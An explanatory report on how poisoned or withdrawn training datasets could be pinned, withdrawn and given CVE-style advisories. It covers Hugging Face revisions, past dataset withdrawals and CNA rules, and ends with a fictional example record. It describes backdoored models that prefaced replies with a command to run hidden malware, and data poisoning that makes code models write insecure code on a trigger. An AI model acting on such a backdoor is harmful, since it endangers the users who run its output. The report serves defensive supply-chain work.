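A developer can avoid later changes to a dataset by specifying a commit hash when loading it, as in `load_dataset("name", revision="<commit hash>")`. Many people don't know about this option. In *Long-term reproducibility for `load_dataset`?*, a user asked whether they could pin a dataset to a version. Their one-line script for loading a set of spam messages had stopped working, and they wanted code that would run for years.

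Pinning also protects against tampering. In November 2026, for example, the security firm malspark found two models on the hub with a remote-access program for Windows hidden at the end of the model file. The program did nothing until an update on 26 November made the models begin every reply with a command to unpack and run it (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). People who had pinned an earlier revision would have had the hidden program on their computers, but not the command that ran it.

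The drawback is that a pin doesn't move when the maintainer fixes something. Suppose the second revision of the invented dataset was current from 1 March to 1 May. A developer who doesn't pin gets the altered rows in any training run between those dates, and clean data afterwards. A developer who pinned in February never gets the altered rows, but one who pinned in April gets them in every run until somebody changes the pin. Pinning therefore makes exposure less likely, since it depends only on the date of the pin, but makes any exposure last much longer.

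Package developers face the same trade-off, but programs like OSV-Scanner can flag bad pinned versions for them. Nobody publishes a list of bad dataset revisions for such a program to check. A script that pins a compromised revision already contains its exact hash, which is all the information a warning would need.

Pins have also been less reliable than they look. When the loading library can't reach the hub, it falls back on copies it saved earlier. A fix that a contributor proposed to Hugging Face in April 2026 describes a bug that made the library ignore the requested revision and load the most recently changed saved copy. A team could therefore request the clean third revision on an offline machine and train on the second instead. The safest course is to keep a separate copy of the data and record a hash of the files themselves.

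### An unconfirmed account of a poisoned dataset

In the May 2026 post *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, a blogger claimed to have tested the hub by uploading 1,000 ordinary Python examples and 50 backdoored ones in October 2025. The blogger gave the upload the name of a supposedly cleaned dataset and copied its description from a popular one. By the blogger's account, the dataset stayed up for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times. Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of the blogger's report in April. Asked whether it could notify the people who had downloaded it, the company replied, "We don't have a mechanism for that."

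Nobody else has confirmed any of this, and the reply from Hugging Face is known only from the post. The dataset's page is gone, and the picture of it in the post is an AI-generated mock-up. The post includes no test of whether a model would learn the backdoor from those 50 rows. The download figure doesn't show how many people were affected, because one project can download the same dataset many times.

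The post also contains mistakes. Its author couldn't find a way to see sample rows before downloading a dataset, but the hub has a viewer for this. In the same month as the supposed upload, *Hubble* (2025), a paper on how language models memorise text, directed readers to the viewer to examine individual rows.

Another claim, that loading a dataset runs code by default, was out of date. Datasets on the hub could once include a loading script, and a user pasted an old warning into *Connection Error when Accessing Dataset URL on Hugging Face* about custom code "which must be executed to correctly load the dataset". By July 2025, the current library instead gave the message "Dataset scripts are no longer supported", which a user reported to Hugging Face. An older installation might still run such a script, but a developer who had updated the library before October 2025 would have got an error.

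The post is therefore weak evidence, but the case for better warnings doesn't depend on it, because the gaps are visible in Hugging Face's own documentation and policy.

### Hub functions beside package functions

Hugging Face does not appear to have introduced dataset advisories recently, although it adds features often. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) has entries on storage, search and billing from February to April. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) for late May and June lists new filters for models and a way to publish from automated systems. The newest entries in mid-November, in Hugging Face's *Changelog*, include passkeys and a viewer for 3D files. None of these entries announces a dataset advisory or a message to past downloaders.

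The hub has general notifications, and webhooks, which alert a program when a repository changes. A team could use them to watch the datasets it relies on, but it would learn only that something had changed. It would then have to find out whether the change was a spelling correction or the removal of 200 poisoned rows.

Maintainers can also write a warning in the dataset card, the description on the dataset's page. The structured part of a card, which programs can read, covers details such as licence and language, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*. A warning in the free text depends on somebody reading it. For at least one dataset, staff added a deprecation notice to the card and, in a separate change, a deprecation warning that apparently ran from the dataset's loading script, according to Hugging Face's *Commit History*. The end of support for these scripts made loading safer,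 but it also removed a way for maintainers to warn people as they loaded the data.

The table sets the main functions of package registries and their alerting tools beside what Hugging Face documents for datasets.

| Function | Packages | Datasets on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Report a problem | Report to a malware database, or a private draft advisory | Public discussion, or an email to the security address |
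| Scan uploads | Scanners look for malicious packages | Scanners look for malicious files and leaked secrets, but don't judge what rows teach a model |
| Publish a numbered record | MAL, GHSA or CVE identifier | None documented; a disabled dataset's page may give a reason |
| List bad versions for programs | Version numbers or ranges in a shared format | None documented, although every revision has a hash |
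| Discourage use | Deprecation notice, often shown during installation | Lower ranking, or free text in the dataset card |
| Withdraw one version | Yank, or deletion of a release | None documented; the owner can rewrite the history |
| Block the whole item | Quarantine | Disabled access |
| Show the status to programs | Four project statuses in the Python standard | A "disabled" field |
| Fix the version in use | Lockfile | Commit hash in the loading code |
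| Match bad versions to projects | OSV-Scanner, Dependabot | None documented |
| Alert existing users | Dependabot alerts | General notifications and webhooks, with no security alert documented |

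## What happened when earlier datasets were withdrawn

Publishers have taken down several well-known datasets, and researchers have tracked what happened to some of them. The results are the best evidence of how much a hub achieves by only disabling a dataset. The publishers acted because of privacy, missing consent, offensive labels or illegal images, and never because of poisoning.

The findings about leftover copies, derived datasets and trained models should also apply to a poisoned dataset, because data spreads in much the same way whatever is wrong with it. Developers would probably be more willing to stop using a poisoned dataset if they heard about the problem, though, because training on it damages their own product. Researchers who kept using a withdrawn collection of faces still got a working model, and the harm fell on the people in the photographs. Poisoned rows are also harder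 to find than known illegal images, which a program can detect by comparing a dataset with lists kept by child-protection groups. Nobody keeps such a list of poisoned rows.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B and NudeNet

LAION-5B was an index of about 5.8 billion images on the web, with a link and a caption for each. Developers used it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. The first warning came in August 2022, when someone used Hugging Face's ordinary reporting system to report an entry that seemed to relate to paedophilia. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, an engineer who had worked on the dataset replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but that they had removed it anyway.

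A researcher's tip about another entry encouraged David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to investigate further. He published the results in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The search used hashing, which lets a program recognise a known image by its fingerprint, and found more than 3,000 suspected cases of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, of which 1,008 were confirmed. The confirmed cases amount to about one entry in 5.8 million, but the true number was probably higher because the team had checked only part of the dataset (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023).

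LAION took all its datasets offline "in an abundance of caution" (Fortune, 2023). After an eight-month clean-up, it released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*. LAION put the number at 2,236 and found the links by comparing the index with lists from child-protection organisations. It urged everyone still using the old version to switch.

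LAION also had to help people clean their derived datasets without giving offenders a list of illegal images, so it removed tens of millions of other entries as well. Anyone can compare the old and new versions and delete whatever is missing from the new one, but they can't tell which of the missing entries linked to illegal images. The maintainers of a poisoned dataset could use the same method to avoid revealing a trigger, but it would work less well because a trigger is a repeated pattern, which an attacker could search for in the removed rows.

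Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel singled out Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit images and recommended that hosts stop distributing versions without safeguards. The model stayed on Hugging Face until the end of August 2024, when the company Runway removed it. Runway described this as the planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, and did not mention the dataset. Another account soon uploaded a copy.

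NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, had a similar problem. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found more than 120 images of known victims in the dataset. Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, had offered NudeNet since 2019 and removed it after the Centre complained. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or its models. Of the 50 works the Centre reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used a NudeNet model. People who have only the model have no illegal files to delete, so they might think a notice about the dataset doesn't concern them.

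### Face datasets that stayed in use

The most carefully measured withdrawals are those of two datasets from 2016. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs of about 100,000 people, many of whom weren't celebrities. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, for testing software that tracks a person from one camera to the next. Both went offline in April 2019, after an investigation found that the people shown hadn't consented and that companies linked to mass surveillance were using the data.

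In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) measured what happened after the withdrawals. In December 2020 they used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to find papers that cited either dataset or a widely cited derivative (another dataset or a trained model). They found about 1,400 papers for each dataset and sampled a fifth of them, spread over the years of publication. Peng then checked whether each sampled paper had actually used the data.

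In the sample, 73 papers from 2020 used DukeMTMC or a derivative, and 54 used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative. Multiplying by five gives about 365 and 270 uses that year. The true figures are probably higher, since the search missed less-cited derivatives and Semantic Scholar doesn't list every paper. But not all of these uses show that people ignored the withdrawal, because some researchers may have obtained the data or submitted their papers before April 2019.

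Only 12 of the 127 uses of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M involved the original datasets that the publishers had withdrawn, so even perfectly effective withdrawals would have left about nine-tenths of the use untouched. All but one of the 73 DukeMTMC uses went through derived datasets, and 63 went through a single one, DukeMTMC-ReID, which was still available. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 papers used the original, 17 used derived datasets and 26 used models already trained on it.

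Earlier withdrawals didn't work perfectly. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reports that somebody uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft deleted it. Microsoft's licence prohibited this, but the licence had disappeared along with the dataset's website.

Neither publisher told people to stop using the data. Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over", and one of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the university's student newspaper. Afterwards, people still asked on Reddit where to find the datasets, and two of the posts mentioned the privacy investigations. They might not have cared, or might not have understood the withdrawal as a request to stop.

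The creators of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnail pictures, were much clearer when they withdrew it in 2020. They explained that other researchers had found racist and misogynist slurs among its labels, and asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Papers with Code, a site that listed datasets and the research using them, put a warning at the top of the dataset's page that it "has been retracted and should not be used".

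There is no comparable count to show whether the clearer notice worked better. Luccioni and colleagues say only that Tiny Images was still widely circulated, used and cited. The withdrawal did not extend to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular sets of labelled pictures drawn from the same collection. They remained in use, and nobody systematically checked whether they had the same problems. The warning on Papers with Code was lost when the site closed in 2025.

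### Why a later count was much lower

Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, counted four projects on GitHub that used the withdrawn dataset MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. They concluded that use of withdrawn datasets was falling.

The two teams counted different things. Peng and colleagues identified six types of model that people commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M, then looked for GitHub projects that offered trained copies. Chen and colleagues searched for the dataset by name. On GitHub they found only tools for cleaning the data, so they searched Google for the name plus "GitHub" and found the four projects. A project built on a ready-made face-recognition model may not mention the dataset the model was trained on, so a search by name would miss it. Use may well have fallen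 between the two counts, but the drop from 21 to four isn't evidence that it did.

| Dataset | Withdrawn | What the creators told users | Uses in the sample of 2020 papers | Projects found by name in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | April 2019 | No explanation on its website | 54 | 4 |
| DukeMTMC | April 2019 | No explanation on its website | 73 | 2 |
| Tiny Images | 2020 | Why they withdrew it, and a request to stop using it and delete copies | Not counted | 2 |

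### A code dataset that asks users to update

The terms of The Stack, a very large collection of source code from GitHub, contain the nearest thing to a recall clause for code data. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, published the dataset in 2022 for pretraining code models. Programmers can ask BigCode to remove their code, so the maintainers need a way to stop people from using old versions.

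To download The Stack, users must log in and accept its terms. They agree to update their copy to the most recent usable version, which the maintainers name in a discussion thread. The maintainers promise to email users when that version changes. Anyone who shares the dataset must include the same terms and require the next user to accept them.

The maintainers have used this system for more than removal requests. For version 1.2, in 2023, they also removed some files they had flagged as malicious. If the invented dataset from earlier had the same terms, its maintainers could name the third revision as the latest usable one and email everyone who had accepted the terms. People who had copied the second revision into their own datasets would also be required to update.

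Nobody appears to have published a study of whether users comply. Such a study would be difficult because downloading the new version doesn't show that someone has deleted the old one. Some model cards list the version used for training, which at least shows what a particular model learned from. For example, the card for BigCode's own StarCoder lists version 1.2.

Experience with other licences suggests that some people would drop the terms when they passed the data on. Peng and colleagues checked whether derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M kept its ban on commercial use. Four of seven derived datasets kept it, but only three of 21 projects offering trained models did. All four datasets derived from DukeMTMC kept its ban, perhaps because its licence explicitly required them to.

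The Stack's clause also covers only the data, not models trained on it. BigCode had trained an earlier model, SantaCoder, on version 1.1, and didn't have to retrain or withdraw it when version 1.2 was released. This may be an acceptable compromise for removal requests, but with a backdoor it would leave the main danger in place, since a developer could update the dataset as required and keep using the compromised model.

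### Corrections that never reach the training data

A dataset with accidental errors can stay in use even after someone publishes a corrected version. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of German bank records from 1994 that researchers use to predict who will repay a loan. Its documentation mixed up the codes for several facts about the borrowers, such as whether they owned their home, rented it or lived there free. A researcher tracked down the original sources and published a corrected dataset in 2019, but the old one has still been widely used. The new dataset had a different name, so people already using the old one might not have come across it.

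A formal public correction doesn't necessarily help either. Scientific journals retract papers found to be unreliable or fraudulent, and the Retraction Watch database lists the retractions in machine-readable form. Anyone building a training dataset from scientific papers could check them against this list. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested whether this had been done for peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for pretraining language models.

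Gracia searched the peS2o collection for the titles and publication years of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and found 12,651 matches. Of 150 matches checked, 145 were correct, so peS2o contained an estimated 12,229 of the retracted papers, or nearly a third. For 115 of the 145 correct matches (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The collection contained almost half of the retracted papers in health and biology.

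These figures should be treated with caution. The matching method got 25 of 30 correct in its first check, which was below the preset standard, and Gracia then measured the error rate on the larger sample without changing the method. An AI model made the judgements, with almost no human review. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool used in the study. Still, a match on title and year is fairly easy to verify, and the lists are public. Even if the estimate is off by a thousand or two, thousands of retracted papers got through.

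The study also covered 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a public index of research. OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of them as retracted, but other works still cited 212 of the 397 a year or more after retraction, so an accurate record isn't enough to stop citations. Package alerts work better because a program compares the record with what each project uses. Researchers have no such check for the papers they cite unless they or their publishers arrange one.

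Labels did make a difference when they were included in the question. Gracia showed five language models pairs of passages from EU law, one with an official error and the other with the correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the correction 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each passage had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. However, the experiment doesn't show that adding labels to training data would have the same effect, and leaving out a poisoned row would be safer than labeling it.

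### Two proposed procedures

Luccioni and colleagues wrote their framework for deprecating datasets after comparing how the creators of six datasets had withdrawn all or part of them. The creators of three gave some public notice, and the other three datasets disappeared from their websites without any. Only the creators of Tiny Images told users to stop using the dataset. The framework asks a dataset's creators to publish a six-part deprecation report.

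| Part | What the creators explain |
|---|---|
| Reasons | Why they are withdrawing the dataset, and who could be harmed |
| Execution and mitigation | How they will restrict access and announce the change, and which derived datasets it affects |
| Appeal | How someone can object, and to whom |
| Timeline | When each step will happen |
| Afterwards | Who may still use the withdrawn data, and for what |
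| Publication check | What authors must declare when they submit a paper to a conference |

The report would come with a permanent identifier for the dataset and a central public list of withdrawn datasets, run by a major conference or professional body. Anyone could use the list to report a problem with a dataset, even if they hadn't created it.

In one worked example, an imaginary lab withdraws six million photographs of faces. The lab emails everyone who applied for the data, having kept their addresses, and asks another site that hosts a copy to remove it and post a notice. The dataset stays up for 30 days after the announcement, and the lab keeps a private copy for researchers who study the dataset's effects.

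Much of this framework would suit a poisoned dataset. Investigators would need the private copy to find the trigger and test models for it. The framework also lets creators delay or limit disclosure when the details could cause more harm, as details of a trigger might. Giving 30 days' notice would be a mistake, because people could train on the poisoned data for another month, but the framework lets creators act faster when the harm is continuing. Appeals would have to come after the dataset was blocked, as they do with a quarantined package.

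*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) adapts these ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Its procedure has three stages. First, someone assesses whether the benchmark is still valid and whether the fault affects all of it. A report then identifies the faulty version, gives the evidence, recommends a replacement and explains how to treat old results. Finally, a notice goes out through the channels where the benchmark first appeared, and directly to users who rely on it for important decisions.

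Two of their additions would help with a poisoned dataset. Partial withdrawal would let the maintainers of the invented dataset withdraw the second revision and keep the other two. The other addition would let a government agency or industry body act when a benchmark's creators have disappeared or refuse to. That matters even more for poisoned data, because the uploader may be the attacker. However, San Joaquin and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are easier to replace than training data. A developer can run an existing model on a better test right away, but changing the training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

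Neither procedure has become standard practice. Three years after the first framework appeared, Longjohn and colleagues wrote that there was still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. The sample reports by San Joaquin and colleagues cover real faults in SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix problems in real software, but the withdrawals they describe are fictional. No agency or benchmark developer appears to have adopted their procedure.

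Conferences have taken up part of the first framework. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, adopted a code of ethics in April 2023. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, who chaired the committee responsible for the code, introduced it in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (2023). Under the code, authors should not use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them, and NeurIPS refers authors to its own list of such datasets. These measures resemble the framework's publication check and central list, although Luccioni's role means their adoption wasn't entirely independent. The framework also reappears in a guide to datasets by Ciston (2025), which two of the framework's authors edited.

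*About Datasets*, Kellenberger's help page for conference authors, has a similar rule. Authors who think they need a withdrawn dataset, for instance to compare fairly with earlier work, must justify using it in detail. The page gives DukeMTMC-ReID as an example, so the rule covers the derived dataset that accounted for most of the continued use of DukeMTMC.

These rules influence researchers who want to publish, and reviewers can enforce them only if authors say what data they used. A company that fine-tunes a code model for its own products doesn't have to submit a paper, and its training software doesn't check the NeurIPS list.

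## Giving a dataset problem an identifier and a public record

Before 1999, security products had no common names for vulnerabilities, so comparing the findings of two products took a lot of manual work. The CVE Program began that year to solve this problem (CVE Program, 2024). Compromised datasets have the same problem today. Hugging Face can post a notice on a dataset's page, and NeurIPS can add the dataset to its list, but model cards and training scripts have no shared identifier to cite.

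A CVE ID is the obvious candidate for identifying a compromised dataset, because security teams and their tools already use CVE IDs. The CVE program's rules don't mention datasets, so whether a compromised dataset gets an ID depends on how it was compromised and who interprets the rules.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs. There were 412 of them in October 2024, including many software companies that cover their own products. OpenAI (2025), for example, assigns IDs for security problems that outsiders report in its systems. All CNAs must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

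The authority whose scope best fits the product gets the first chance to assign an ID. If the problem is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether there is a vulnerability. If it finds one, it has another 72 hours to direct a different authority to assign the ID. A dataset from a university group would probably go to an authority of last resort, which handles whatever the others don't cover. In theory, the dataset could have an ID within a week.

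Under the rules, a vulnerability is one or more weaknesses in a "Product" that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

The rules leave the meaning of "Product" to a separate glossary. The March 2021 edition of that glossary, the CVE Program's *Terminology*, had no entry for the word and limited vulnerabilities to software, firmware, hardware and services. The current definition of a vulnerability no longer has that limit. A record must identify the product by details such as its supplier, name, versions and dates, and a dataset on a hub has all of these. But the parts of a product that a record should name, such as modules, functions and commands, are parts of programs. An authority could call a public dataset a Product, but that would be a broad reading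 of the word.

Some authorities would refuse to give a dataset problem an identifier. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, which cover a small family of programming languages, require the problem to be in publicly released software. They also quote a definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic", and a dataset that is just a table of requests and answers contains no such logic.

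It is easier to argue that bad data can be a weakness. CVE records normally classify a problem by its type in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. According to CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, the catalogue defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. When a dataset is poisoned, however, the insecure behaviour occurs in the model trained on it.

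Several other rules matter for datasets.

| Rule | What it requires | Effect on a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 | A condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability | Excludes errors that only make a model less useful |
| 4.1.7 | General-purpose, deliberately malicious code must not count | Probably excludes a dataset built to do harm |
| 4.1.8 | A product that someone modified to make it malicious may count | Could include a hijacked dataset |
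| 4.2.3 | The type of technology can't be the sole basis for a decision | An authority can't refuse just because the problem involves AI |
| 4.2.13 | Products that share vulnerable code share one ID | Could give a dataset and its copies the same ID |
| 4.2.18 | Vulnerabilities built in for teaching or research get no ID | Keeps deliberately insecure examples, such as Cybernative's, out of the catalogue |
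| 4.4.3 | An authority that can't decide should assign an ID | Favours unclear cases |

### Applying the rules to a compromised dataset

The case for assigning an identifier is strongest for a hijacked dataset, like the invented one with 200 altered rows, because it closely resembles the "trojan horses, backdoors, or similar supply chain compromises" in rule 4.1.8. A well-known software precedent is the backdoor that an attacker slipped into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, which received the identifier CVE-2024-3094 in 2024.

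But the rule only says that such a product "may" count, so two authorities could reach different decisions about the same dataset. The option was already in the 2024 version of the rules. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes the same two rules on malicious products from that version, where they were numbered 4.1.8 and 4.1.9, so an older article that cites rule 4.1.8 may mean the exclusion of malicious code, which is now 4.1.7.

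A dataset that was malicious from its first revision probably can't get a CVE ID. Rule 4.1.7 might not exclude it, since the rule is arguably about code and nobody runs the rows of a dataset, but an ID would still require a weakness in a Product, and a dataset built to do harm works as intended. Calling the attacker's copy of a famous dataset a modified product wouldn't help much, because the original is still clean. The copy resembles a malicious package with a name close to a popular one, which normally gets a malware record instead of a CVE ID.

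Poisoned code in a dataset would probably not qualify for an ID if an attacker had uploaded it, but the same rows may qualify if an honest uploader had unknowingly collected them from public repositories. Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other authorities should agree, so an honest uploader could help to get an ID.

This makes intent important, and intent is hard to prove from data. Suppose all 200 rows with the trigger have insecure answers, compared with 5% of the other rows. If the rows were independent, the probability of this by chance would be 0.05 to the power of 200, which is effectively zero. But they may not be independent. One careless programmer who used unusual wording and habitually wrote insecure code could have written all 200. The pattern shows that the rows have something in common, but not that anyone meant harm. The hub's history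 identifies the account that uploaded them, but someone other than its owner may have been using it.

For datasets, it would be better to publish a record as soon as someone has confirmed the danger, and to leave the question of intent open. Intent is harder to judge in a dataset than in malware, where a program that sends passwords to a stranger has a fairly obvious purpose.

Accidental corruption is the weakest case for a CVE ID. If a script shifts the answers by one row, the resulting model mostly just performs badly, and rule 4.1.2 excludes that kind of problem. A script that mistakes the column of insecure code for the correct one does create a security problem, but an authority could still reply that an attacker would exploit the programs the model writes, not the dataset.

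In 2024, the CVE Program's AI Working Group discussed the similar question of whether a model that generates vulnerable code deserves an ID. Its members noted that models write both secure and insecure code, so an answer might require statistics, and that IDs aren't meant for poor responses. They thought a model might qualify if it violated a security policy, but providers rarely specify what their models won't generate. By that reasoning, a corrupted dataset would have a better claim to an ID if its maintainers had promised secure answers in its card, which would give careful maintainers a reason not to make such promises.

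### One ID or hundreds

Suppose people copied the second revision of the invented dataset into ten other datasets and trained 300 models, each on one of them. If copied rows count as shared vulnerable code, rule 4.2.13 gives all eleven datasets the single ID that a recall needs.

The models are harder to fit under the rules because they contain weights adjusted by training and none of the dataset's rows. If an authority decides that the models don't share vulnerable code, or isn't sure, it should give them different IDs. Each model also needs its own repair, which is another reason under the rules for separate IDs. A strict reading could therefore produce up to 300 more IDs for one act of sabotage. If a company offers a model only as a service, it may be the authority with the first chance to assign that model an ID.

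A better arrangement would follow the rules for software libraries. When a product updates a library to remove a vulnerability, the update doesn't count as a new vulnerability, and the product's advisory should cite the library's ID. A model's advisory could likewise cite the dataset's ID. Anyone searching for that ID would then find every model whose maker had published a warning.

### The case against CVE IDs for models and data

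NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against extending the CVE system. It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database through a badly written application. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application. NVIDIA argues that a model responding to a manipulated input is likewise doing what it was trained to do, so any CVE ID should be assigned to the software around it.

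The comparison is reasonable for attacks that work on nearly every model, but it doesn't fit poisoning, because a backdoored model isn't working as its developer designed it. NVIDIA partly accepts this and makes an exception for deliberately backdoored models, because the poisoned weights are a discrete item that people can track. It assigns poisoned datasets to "supply chain security mechanisms" instead.

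NVIDIA's own test gives a different result. The test is whether an ID would help users identify and fix a specific problem or would only record that AI models have known weaknesses. The second revision of the hypothetical dataset is one item with one hash and a clean replacement, so it is at least as easy to track as a set of poisoned weights. Giving IDs only to the models would also be inefficient, because 300 separate records would describe the effects of a source that had no record.

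The mechanisms NVIDIA has in mind include checks on where data came from and whether it is authentic. These checks would catch a file that someone altered on its way to the user, but not poisoned data that an attacker published through the maintainer's own account, because that file would be authentic. They also don't warn anyone who already has the poisoned data.

Still, NVIDIA could be right that the CVE List is the wrong place. Most malicious packages don't get CVE IDs because they have their own database, but nobody has built an equivalent for datasets.

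The security company Palo Alto Networks writes in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that the CVE Program has historically excluded harmful items such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets, which leaves blind spots. The company wants new AI standards to build on the CVE Program because people already trust and use it. The company overstates the exclusion, since the program's rule 4.1.8 could allow a CVE ID for a hijacked product. An ID alone also wouldn't remove the blind spots, because few projects keep a list of their datasets that an alerting tool could check.

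The CVE Program has been slow to decide which AI cases should get IDs. Its AI Working Group was drafting a position in early January 2025, according to the CVE Board (2025). Later that month, the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey of the group's members on the question had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025). The draft concentrated on prompt injection, in which hostile text overrides a model's instructions, and on flaws in how software loads model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves.

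That view is close to NVIDIA's, and the two aren't entirely independent, since Erick Galinkin, who represented NVIDIA at a CVE forum in July 2026, had helped present the working group's progress in 2024. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and no final version appears to have come out. The list of changes in the August 2026 rules includes nothing about AI models or data.

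In 2020, Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, used a thought experiment to work through what would change at each stage, from discovery to response, if flaws in machine-learning algorithms and trained models received CVE IDs. One benefit they saw was better communication between researchers who study these flaws and people who run affected systems. They didn't focus on datasets, but the same benefit would apply. A researcher who finds poisoned rows and an engineer who maintains a code model may never read the same publications, but an ID gives them the same term to search for.

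So far, the CVE List contains few AI problems of any kind. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The agents classed 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of these were traditional vulnerabilities in the software used to build AI. The other third, 0.52% of all the records, involved attacks on AI itself. The results depend on the agents' judgement, and they measure what people have recorded, which may be very different from how often attacks happen. Maugeri also found that some types of attack were underrepresented.

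### Flaws that aren't vulnerabilities

Two earlier cases show how unpredictable CVE decisions about AI have been. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter that let attackers build a copy of its model from the scores it gave out. The weakness got a CVE ID, although exploiting it took a large number of example emails. Researchers also found a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the bypass, but it got no CVE ID.

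Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a separate process for "flaws", which they define as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Developers would write longer model cards that state what the model is for, and could later extend the scope to common uses they hadn't foreseen. An independent panel would settle disputes, and an automated system would help reproduce reported problems.

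The definition avoids two of the difficulties with the CVE rules. Nobody has to prove intent, and the harm doesn't have to be a security problem, so accidental corruption qualifies as well as sabotage. The panel would also help when a maintainer denies a report, especially if the maintainer planted the corrupted rows.

The proposal would still need changes to cover datasets. A flaw is a behaviour of a model, and a dataset has no behaviour until someone trains a model on it. The automated check could train one small model on the reported revision and another on a clean one, then compare their answers. Dataset cards would have to state the intended content as precisely as the longer model cards state a model's purpose. Two of the three authors worked at Hugging Face, which is well placed to try this, but the hub's documented reporting process for datasets has no such panel or check. The planned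 pilot had not yet begun in 2024.

### Databases outside the CVE Program

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open-source collection of failures in AI models, datasets and systems. It has its own identifiers, its records can mark the affected item as a dataset, and its categories include data poisoning. Its scope suits dataset problems much better than the CVE List's does. But AVID is far smaller, and if a record identifies a dataset only by name, a program can't determine from it which revisions or rows are bad. None of the common package-alerting tools appears to use AVID for warnings about training data.

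*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposed another dedicated database, with 15 fields for each record. The fields are a useful checklist, covering the root cause, the impact, the affected products, how to exploit the problem and how to reduce the risk. But each record mainly describes a model or an AI system, so a poisoned dataset would appear as the cause of a problem in that model or system, and there is no field for listing the bad rows.

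The OSV format, which package databases already use to trigger alerts, may be the easiest to adapt. Its ecosystems don't appear to include a dataset hub, so listing a dataset by name is awkward. But OSV can also identify affected versions by a range of Git commits, which would work for Hugging Face because it keeps datasets in Git repositories. A publisher could therefore record the bad revision of the original dataset without waiting for OSV to add an ecosystem.

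Somebody would still have to run the database, check the reports and write a program that compares the database's records with training scripts. OpenSSF runs a database of malicious packages and checks the reports submitted to it. A database for datasets could copy that arrangement and add fields for information that doesn't apply to packages.

### An example record

The following record of the invented incident is entirely fictional. Its ID begins with CVE-1900, a prefix the CVE Program reserves for examples, so nobody should mistake it for the ID of a real vulnerability.

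| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | DATA-2026-0001, also known as CVE-1900-0001 |
| Hub address | Hugging Face, dataset `example-lab/code-requests` |
| First bad revision | `4be91c7`, published 1 March 2026 |
| First clean revision after it | `a90d2f3`, published 1 May 2026 |
| Altered rows | A file of SHA-256 hashes for 200 rows, with separate hashes for each request and answer |
| Kind of harm | A model trained on these rows may write insecure code when a request contains a certain trigger |
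| Evidence | A comparison of the revisions; two of three test models trained on the bad revision showed the behaviour, and none of three trained on the clean one did |
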